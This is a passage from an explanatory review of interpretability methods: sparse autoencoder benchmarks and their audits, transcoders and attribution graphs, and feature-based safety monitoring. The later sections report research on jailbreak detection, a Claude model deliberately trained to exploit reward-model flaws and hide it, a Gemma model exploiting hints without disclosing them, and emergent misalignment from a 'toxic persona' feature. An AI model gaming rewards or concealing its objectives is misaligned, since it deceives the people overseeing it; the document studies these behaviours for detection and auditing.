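This equals αd only if e · d = 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce that, and many features end up with e · d near zero. These features also tend to be missing from a second dictionary.

Brzozowski and Chung fix the product at 1 for every feature. On Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries from different seeds agree more throughout training and nearly eliminated dead features. Their main experiments used 50 million tokens. Runs with 500 million tokens also showed better reconstruction and fewer dead features, but the comparison between seeds seems to come from the shorter runs. Longer training raises agreement anyway, so the method could improve agreement less in longer runs.

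Agreement between autoencoders can also be misleading, because it can result from a shared starting point. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of an earlier method, Archetypal SAEs, to shared initialisation. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope release had started from the same seed. This may partly explain the good results of an earlier study that matched features across neighbouring layers of that release.

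### What SAEBench measures

If reproducibility isn't the goal, a dictionary can still prove its worth by being useful. SAEBench combines eight tests:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | How well a description predicts when a feature is active |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features identify a labelled concept |
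| Absorption | How often other features take over from a first-letter feature |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan but leave its language French |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features removes a bias from a classifier, such as using gender to predict profession |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact |
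| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes knowledge of biology but little else |

Karvonen and colleagues ran the tests on more than 200 autoencoders, trained in seven ways on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. With fewer than 100 active features on Gemma, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best and Matryoshka came fifth. But at typical sparsity, Matryoshka scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. Larger dictionaries gave better reconstructions and descriptions, but for most training methods they scored worse on absorption and SCR.

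A dictionary chosen for its reconstruction quality would therefore often have been a worse choice for other purposes. This matters for the scaling laws behind the Claude and GPT-4 runs, which track training loss or reconstruction error. A lower loss is still useful, and Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. Their results may also depend on the language model, since Matryoshka's lead on SCR disappeared on Pythia-160M.

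### An audit of the benchmark

In May 2026, one of SAEBench's co-authors examined six of its tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, began by scoring the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times with different random seeds. Any variation had to come from the test, because the dictionary never changed. From that variation, Chanin calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference means anything:

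| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The TPP threshold is nearly as large as the score itself, so a single comparison tells a researcher almost nothing.

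Chanin then scored autoencoders repeatedly during training, when a sensible measure should improve. SCR and TPP, computed with 500 features deleted, both declined as training progressed. A second set of runs compared four slightly different Matryoshka designs, each trained from three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different design scored best for each seed.

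The last part of the audit tested whether the benchmarks measure the right thing, using SynthSAEBench, an artificial data set with known features. These features are 16,384 random directions, some common and some rare. About two thirds of them belong to hierarchies in which a narrow feature can be active only if its parent is. Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of the active directions. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on these activations and compared their benchmark scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones.

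Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, with a rank correlation between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved at least one feature common enough for the dictionary to cover. TPP's correlation with true quality was about zero with 10 features deleted. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 features deleted but −0.64 with 500. Even with 10 deleted, SCR ranked 11 of the trained autoencoders above a perfect dictionary that Chanin built from the true directions.

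Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP. The larger probing suite was the most reliable test, but even it doesn't reliably distinguish variants of one design. Dropping SCR and TPP weakens the support for SAEBench's main finding, because they were two of the five tests on which Matryoshka led. Matryoshka's leads on absorption, which the audit didn't cover, and on RAVEL are better evidence, so the warning about reconstruction still seems right. The SCR gains that Brzozowski and Chung report for aligned training are therefore weak evidence.

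### Autoencoders on random networks

A score meant to show that an autoencoder has found what a model learned should be low for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and score the descriptions.

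In many settings, the scores were about as good as those for the trained models, particularly for larger models (up to 6.9 billion parameters). Variance explained was often similar too. Scores fell to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The control suggests why features from random networks can score well. A random network still gives the same word the same starting vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and a description that names the word will score well. Consistent with this, features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers.

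High average description scores are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has captured anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues stress that they aren't claiming autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Some of the evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet also still holds, because random weights could hardly produce a feature that is active on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, or one that distinguishes a misspelled variable from a misspelled word in walking directions.

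### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a softer version, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The main tests used 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B:

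| Autoencoder | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Probing with one feature (BatchTopK) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | – | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The softer version also nearly matched full training on description scores, at 0.88 to 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks can't be used to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

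That conclusion is too broad for some of the tests. The softer autoencoder, which comes closest to full training, isn't very random and can still learn a great deal. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training favours, whereas two directions chosen uniformly at random in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are the better test, and they did clearly worse on reconstruction and RAVEL.

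The probing result is more damaging, because a frozen random decoder did as well as a trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. Finding one feature that detects sentiment is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary, although that feature may still be a good detector.

### What artificial data can settle

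Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. With a more realistic mix of common and rare features, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common features. Every design still explained about 71% of the variance.

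A dictionary can therefore get a respectable reconstruction score even when almost all its features are wrong, which no experiment on a real model could have shown so directly. Real dictionaries are not necessarily this bad. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.1, so 20 active features add interference of roughly 0.1 × √20, or 0.45, to every reading, compared with a strength of about 1 for a feature that is present. In Gemma's residual stream, even 100 active features in random directions would add only about 0.21.

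The ranking of methods can also depend on how researchers generate the data. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, trained autoencoders on the same artificial data expressed in two coordinate systems, one of which stretched some directions up to 100 times more than others. Autoencoders trained in the system used to generate the features had a recovery score of 0.84 in both cases. Those trained in the other system scored 0.50 when the features were generated in the unstretched system and 0.48 when they were generated in the stretched one. Nobody knows which coordinates are right for a real language model.

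## Tracing computation through features

Even a dictionary with the right features would only list what a model represents at one layer. Suppose the prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the features active in a middle layer include ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin. The list would look the same whether the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, with the Texas feature active for some unrelated reason.

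Telling these cases apart requires knowing which features cause which others, and the MLPs make this hard to determine. A feature's direction usually affects many neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function, so the effect on a later feature depends on what else is active. The attribution scores described earlier approximate these steps to estimate one feature's effect on the output, but they don't show the intermediate effects.

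### Transcoders

A transcoder replaces the hard part with something simpler. It reads an MLP's input and learns to produce that MLP's output through a small number of active features. As in a sparse autoencoder, each feature has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d. If feature s is in an earlier layer than feature t, on the same token, its direct contribution to t through the residual stream is

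contribution = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

Here a_s is the strength of feature s. The dot product is a weight that doesn't depend on the prompt, apart from a rescaling step that most models apply before each layer. If a_s is 4 and the dot product is 0.5, feature s adds 2 to the raw value of feature t, regardless of which neurons the original MLP would have used. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes how to use these contributions to trace a computation backwards. Researchers start from a late feature, find the earlier features and attention heads that contribute most to it, and then do the same for each of those.

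A skip transcoder adds a linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so the sparse features only have to account for the rest. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that this gives a better trade-off between how interpretable the features are and how much the model's predictions suffer. This advantage doesn't seem to extend to tracing. In a joint review by five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers found that skip transcoders for GPT-2 reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately but generally accounted for less of the computation. They suspect that the linear path passes on errors from earlier layers.

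### Concepts spread over several layers

A transcoder trained on one MLP may capture only part of a concept that the model computes across several MLPs. Ordinary superposition spreads a concept over several neurons, and in cross-layer superposition those neurons are in different layers. This is plausible because every MLP adds its output to the same residual stream, so two consecutive MLPs can act almost like two halves of one larger MLP. If layer 5 adds 0.6 of a concept's direction and layer 6 adds the other 0.4, later layers receive the whole concept, but a dictionary trained on either MLP's output captures only part of it.

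Separate dictionaries also duplicate a persistent concept at each layer, and crosscoders are meant to avoid this duplication. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with five layers. Two concepts are present throughout, and the model combines them into a third that is present in the last three layers. Separate dictionaries would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with arrows connecting each copy to the next, while an ideal crosscoder would need only three features.

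On the residual stream of an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. At large compute budgets, however, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach a given loss. Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and weakened gradually in the layers before and after it, and their direction often changed across layers. This pattern is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but the model could also be computing a concept in one layer and amplifying it in the next.

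More recent work suggests that crosscoder features are shared across fewer layers than they appear to be. According to *fmxcoders* (ICML 2026), a standard crosscoder feature's decoder weights are spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers determine whether the feature is active.

The cross-layer transcoder combines the two approaches. Each feature reads from one layer and helps produce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can represent a concept that several MLPs build up or repeat.

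| Method | What a feature reads | What it helps produce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | The same activation |
| Transcoder | One MLP's input | That MLP's output |
| Skip transcoder | One MLP's input | That MLP's output, together with a linear path |
| Crosscoder | Activations at several layers | The same activations |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | The activation at one layer | Activations at that layer and later ones |
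| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and later ones |

### Building an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to diagram how a model produces one token on one prompt. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features in total on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from October 2024.

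Their first step is to replace every MLP with the transcoder's version of its output. For layer ℓ, this is

ŷ_ℓ = W^(1→ℓ) a_1 + W^(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W^(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here a_1 is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and W^(1→ℓ) contains the vectors that those features add at layer ℓ. Every feature has a separate vector for each layer it writes to, so training takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 GPU. They found that this design performs at least as well as separate transcoders trained with the same compute.

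The resulting replacement model often gives a different answer from the original, because small errors in one layer affect the next. The second step therefore adapts it to a single prompt. The researchers run the original model on that prompt, record the transcoder's error at every token and layer, and add each error back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each attention head copies from each earlier token, at their values from the original run. They freeze the rescaling before each layer too. The new version gives exactly the same output as the original because it was built to, so the match is not evidence that the two work the same way.

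With everything else frozen, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The third step is to compute the direct effect of each node (an active feature, input token, error or possible output token) on each later node. The effect is again the strength of the source times a weight, but the weight now covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The effects on a feature add up to its raw value. If a Texas feature receives 3 from Dallas features, 0.5 from a feature for states and 1 from an error node, its raw value is 4.5, and two ninths of it comes from the error. Nothing feeds into an error node, so that share can't be traced further back.

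Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the fourth step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute value of each connection and scale the inputs to each node to add up to 1. If A is the table of scaled connections, the influence of one node on another along all paths is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

For example, a two-step path with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes their product, 0.2. Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. A person then groups similar features by hand, such as three features for "digital" in different contexts, because no automatic method Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough.

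The finished graph is only a hypothesis, so the last step is to change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. These tests fix the altered MLP outputs up to a chosen layer and let the later layers run. Some agreement is guaranteed because the tests use the same fixed weights as the graph. If the graph has feature A exciting B, and B exciting C, then suppressing A will almost automatically suppress B, so the informative results are the effects on C and the output.

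### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the Dallas prompt, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas feed into features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a group of features that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also connects Dallas features directly to Austin features, so a shortcut seems to exist alongside the two-step route.

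The researchers settled the labels and groups before testing them. Suppressing the Dallas features made the Texas features less active but left the "say a capital" group largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" group, Haiku produced words that weren't capitals.

They then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the most convincing of the tests, because a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, although some needed stronger activation. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku can use Texas as an intermediate step, but they don't measure how much of the normal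 answer comes from that step and how much from the shortcut.

Other case studies in the paper include Haiku planning a rhyme before writing the line, a result that researchers re-examined in 2026.

### How often it works

| Question | Figure | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the replacement model choose the same next token? | 50% | The 18-layer model, before errors are added back |
| How large is the error in the MLP outputs? | 11.5% and 21.7% | The 18-layer model and Haiku |
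| How much influence on the output starts at error nodes? | 39% | One example prompt, 18-layer model |
| How often does a graph give a satisfying account? | About a quarter of prompts | Haiku |

The 50% figure covers only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. The 39% comes from a graph for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone". With separate transcoders for each layer, the figure was 63%. These last two figures come from a single prompt and aren't averages, but they give an idea of how much cross-layer features can help.

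The last figure is the researchers' impression, and they say success is hard to quantify. Even a satisfying graph shows only a small fraction of what the model does. In the worst cases, error nodes hide everything of interest. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why it refused. When a graph works, an experienced person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two.

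Across 20 prompts on the research model, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. A separate test disturbed both the original model and its error-corrected replacement. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the match became much worse over further layers. Graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

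### Why attention goes where it does

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attends to particular tokens, and sometimes that is the whole explanation for its output. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" features on the earlier token promoting the answer, but it doesn't show why Haiku attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it doesn't show how Haiku identified the right option.

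Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. A head calculates a score for each pair of tokens, one looking for information (the query) and one that may supply it (the key). If features describe both tokens, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum of (query feature strength × key feature strength × weight of the pair) + remaining terms

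If a feature for "a question needs an answer" has strength 2, a "correct answer" feature has strength 3, and the pair's weight is 0.5, they add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. The remaining terms come from constants and reconstruction errors.

The researchers also had to find which heads carried each connection. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible routes between them multiplies with every layer. With 32 heads per layer and the option of bypassing them, five layers allow 33⁵ routes, or about 39 million. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using residual-stream autoencoders at every layer, so each connection crosses only one layer, but this makes steps through the MLPs nonlinear again.

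On the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads attended to tokens with "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for an answer. Moving those features from option B to another option changed Haiku's choice. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

When Haiku was asked questions such as whether a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended to "banana" if the colour fitted, and another group if it didn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Unexpectedly, Haiku didn't seem to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question.

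The explanation is still incomplete. Tokens compete for a head's attention, so a full account must also cover why the head didn't attend to other tokens, and researchers have to look for the effects of this competition by hand. Error nodes also prevented Kamath and colleagues from fully tracing how the "correct answer" features arise.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) identifies small subspaces that attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B use to match tokens, and calculates how much each subspace contributes to the attention score. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduces an interactive tool for examining how a head behaves across a large collection of text.

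### From one prompt to a general rule

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. In the joint review, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call such graphs "execution traces" because they can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

Many of the fixed weights between transcoder features are misleading to someone looking for general rules. Because millions of features share one residual stream, two unrelated features can have a large weight between them by accident. The interference described earlier for directions therefore affects connections too. An accidental weight does no harm if the two features are never active together, but someone reading the weights can't tell that it is accidental.

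Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

adjusted weight = weight × (average of a_s × a_t) / (average of a_t)

A connection with a weight of 2 and a second factor of 0.001 has an adjusted weight of 0.002. A connection with a weight of 0.1 and a second factor of 3 has an adjusted weight of 0.3, so it ranks much higher than the first. For a feature that promotes names of games, this adjustment replaced many unrelated connections with sensible ones. But the adjusted weight depends heavily on which features occur together, so it hides inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from being active, the two never occur together and the adjusted weight is zero.

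For addition, the researchers could avoid the problem by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and keeping only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For 36 + 59, one path in Haiku combined the final digits 6 and 9 to get an answer ending in 5, while others estimated the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if Haiku were adding 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

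Even here, the features may describe only part of the rule. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs instead contain many features that each handle particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may be splitting the helix into separate features, as happened with the character counts.

### Inactive features and long texts

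Graphs normally contain only active features, but an inactive feature can be the reason for an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku confidently answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that the default features were suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The comparison works when researchers already suspect what matters, but finding the important inactive features among tens of millions without a hypothesis was still an open problem in the joint review.

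Long texts are hard to trace mainly because they have so many active features. Haiku's largest transcoder has about 235 per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens has about 235,000, which form nearly 28 billion possible pairs. A full graph needs a separate backward pass through the model for each active feature. Researchers can reduce the work by computing only the most influential nodes, but the joint review lists graphs for thousands of tokens as a goal for future work. Der and colleagues' turn-averaged features (2026) are one attempt to make long conversations manageable.

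### Shortcuts that exist only in the transcoder

Cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent the computation while matching every MLP output. Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A transcoder could use one feature for each step. But if A always leads to C, the first feature can produce both outputs by itself, because it can write to later layers. The sparsity penalty favors this solution because it needs one fewer active feature, and the graph then shows A leading directly to C.

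*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, also from ICML 2026, shows that cross-layer transcoders replaced the multi-step computation of a small model, whose logical steps were known in advance, with a sum of single steps. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues had already described a similar case. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, while the cross-layer version showed only features in the first layer.

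The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is the least certain part of the graph, because the transcoder may have created some of it. The evidence that Texas is an intermediate step is more reliable, because it comes from changing the original model and observing its answer.

Training separate transcoders does not create this incentive, but they produce longer graphs and had similar accuracy in the disturbance tests. Anthropic has also tried replacing MLPs with sparse mixtures of linear transforms.

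### Open tools and newer models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that lets outside researchers make their own graphs of open models, and a website where anyone can explore the results. The library first supported two small models, Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model with a billion parameters, and later added Qwen3 4B. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website by the time of the joint review. EleutherAI and Goodfire built their own versions, which reproduced many of the original findings, though the behaviours in small models were often less interesting.

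Training the transcoders is still the step that needs the most compute. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides an open library for it, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) proposes letting the number of active features vary between layers. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes ready-made cross-layer transcoders. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar applied these to a Gemma model that they had trained to exploit hints without mentioning the hints in its reasoning.

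Other projects have extended the method. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that processes images. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features that contribute to a linear probe's reading instead of an output token. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looks for signs of faulty reasoning in the shape of each step's graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates some of the grouping that people had done by hand.

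Public work on newer production models is harder to find. One example is Goel and colleagues' test of desperation features in Claude Haiku 4.5, described earlier. They followed selected features into later layers, which is a narrower task than explaining a whole answer. Their test did not provide a new estimate of how often a full graph succeeds.

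## Features in safety audits and monitoring, compared with simpler tools

A safety team that monitors a model usually knows what it wants to catch, such as requests for help with a crime, and can collect labelled examples. A team that audits a model may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. A dictionary, unlike a linear probe, can be trained without labelled examples, so dictionaries should have their biggest advantage in audits. However, most of the careful comparisons concern detection, which is much easier to score.

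### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They wanted a test that people outside interpretability would care about, so they chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The detector had to work even when a prompt included a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's refusals.

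They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts, including both harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some of the harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like its word count. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless uses of harmful text that were not in the training set.

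A linear probe computes its score from the whole activation. A sparse probe uses only the strengths of k chosen features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b

Smith and colleagues expected the sparse probe to do better on the new prompts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental patterns. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

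| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New prompts and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, on the activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear, on the reconstruction | about 0.002 lower | about 0.048 lower |
| Sparse, about 20 features | nearly perfect | distinctly worse |
| Sparse, one feature | too weak to fit the training set | below the linear probe |

The result was the opposite of what they had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

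The second row of the table suggests one reason. The score that a linear probe gives an activation x has two parts:

w · x = w · x̂ + w · (x − x̂)

A probe trained on the reconstruction x̂ has no access to the reconstruction error. This hardly mattered on familiar prompts, but on new ones the probe ranked about one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe trained on the full activation. The dictionary apparently discards information that matters most on new prompts.

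Smith and colleagues also suggest other explanations, and their data can't show which is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may have learned the relevant concepts badly. Accidental patterns may also have features of their own, so restricting a probe to a few features would not prevent it from relying on those patterns.

While preparing the data, the researchers found that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this pattern and others before the final comparison, so the dictionary improved the data for every probe, including the linear probe that outperformed it. They doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

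### The same comparison on 113 data sets

A single task could be a bad fit for the method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested it on 113 classification data sets. They focused on conditions that should favour a small set of meaningful features: little training data, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

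With that many data sets, any reasonable method will do best on some of them by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to a researcher's usual options would improve results. For each data set, they picked the method that scored best on validation data, once from the standard classifiers alone and once with the autoencoder probes included, and compared the two choices on separate test data. The autoencoder probes did best on some data sets, but including them gave no consistent improvement.

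Researchers also found that simple methods gave results similar to those from features in uses that had looked promising, such as finding accidental patterns and mislabelled data. One feature identified grammatical sentences about as accurately as the official labels of a well-known grammar data set, which turned out to contain many errors. To find an accidental pattern without using features, a researcher can read the ordinary text that a linear probe scores highest.

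Other detection results mostly agree. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research found linear probes better than autoencoder probes at detecting deception. But an Anthropic team found that features had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when it used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this kind of pooling can beat a probe on a single token, but doesn't consistently beat a probe that learns which tokens to weigh most. The poor steering scores in AxBench are consistent with this overall pattern.

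These results count against sparse autoencoders but are encouraging for monitoring, because the method that outperformed them also reads activations, takes very little compute, and worked almost perfectly on a task that seems complicated.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The main counterexample comes from Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, needed to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had to train its detectors on invented messages, but the detectors had to work on real ones in English and Japanese.

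Goodfire ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model running alongside the one that answers users. Goodfire trained some personal-data detectors on the activations from a middle layer and others on the strengths of 32,768 features from the same layer. On real messages, the feature-based detector caught more of the personal data than any detector that used raw activations, and its performance fell much less when it moved from invented to real messages. Rakuten deployed the feature-based detector. Goodfire calls this the first known use of sparse autoencoders in a company's safeguards for a language model.

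Some of the feature-based detector's other advantages have little to do with features. It had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to do the task. It was also 10 to 500 times cheaper than large models of similar accuracy, but a detector that uses raw activations has the same cost advantage. A smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task did as well as the feature-based detector at finding the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and better when partial matches counted.

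Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and its co-authors at Rakuten were its customers, so both companies had an interest in reporting success. The real messages are private, so outsiders can't repeat the key test. Goodfire also tried several classifiers and used the best one for each type of input, which both times was a kind of decision-tree model. Decision trees usually split the data on one number at a time. This suits features much better than the residual stream, whose individual coordinates have no special meaning. If Goodfire chose the classifiers by their scores on invented messages, a plain linear probe might have generalized better to real ones.

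Still, the result is plausible. Goodfire points out that its task labels individual tokens, whereas earlier studies classified whole prompts, and that its training and test data may have differed more. Goodfire's dictionary was also small relative to the model, which may have limited feature splitting. The raw-activation detectors did better when Goodfire tested on English alone, though that comparison used different dictionaries and only test data similar to the training data. Trying features is reasonable when the training data are a poor match for real use, but one deployment doesn't overturn the results on 113 data sets.

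### Searching for a planted objective

Discovery is harder to test, because researchers can score an audit only if they already know what there was to find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic project, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) solved this by training a known hidden objective into a Claude model. They first trained the model on documents about flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws, such as a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. The resulting model also exploited flaws that it had only read about.

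Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read replies, did not find it.

The contest shows that access matters, but not how much the features contributed, since the successful teams could also search the training data. A follow-up study compared eight techniques, but it was a weaker test because the researchers already knew the answer. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly research digest, feature analysis and data analysis were the most effective. Searching the training data by keyword worked only for someone who already knew what to look for. Features helped auditors work out what to look for, because an auditor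 could start from an odd reply, see which features were active, and read the text that normally activates them.

Some simpler methods also looked promising. When the researchers had the model play a character other than its usual assistant, it revealed information that it withheld as the assistant. The digest also points out that the planted documents made the cause easier to find than in a real case, where a behaviour could come from many weak influences in the training data. Those documents described flaws the model had learned to exploit, so a feature that led an auditor to one of them gave a strong hint about the objective.

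### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used features to explain a problem that nobody had deliberately planted in the model. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI's researchers ran the same prompts through the model before and after such fine-tuning and looked for the features that had become more active. They then steered the model with those features to see which ones changed its behaviour.

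The most influential feature, called "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models reduced them. Its activity also helped predict which fine-tuned models would misbehave.

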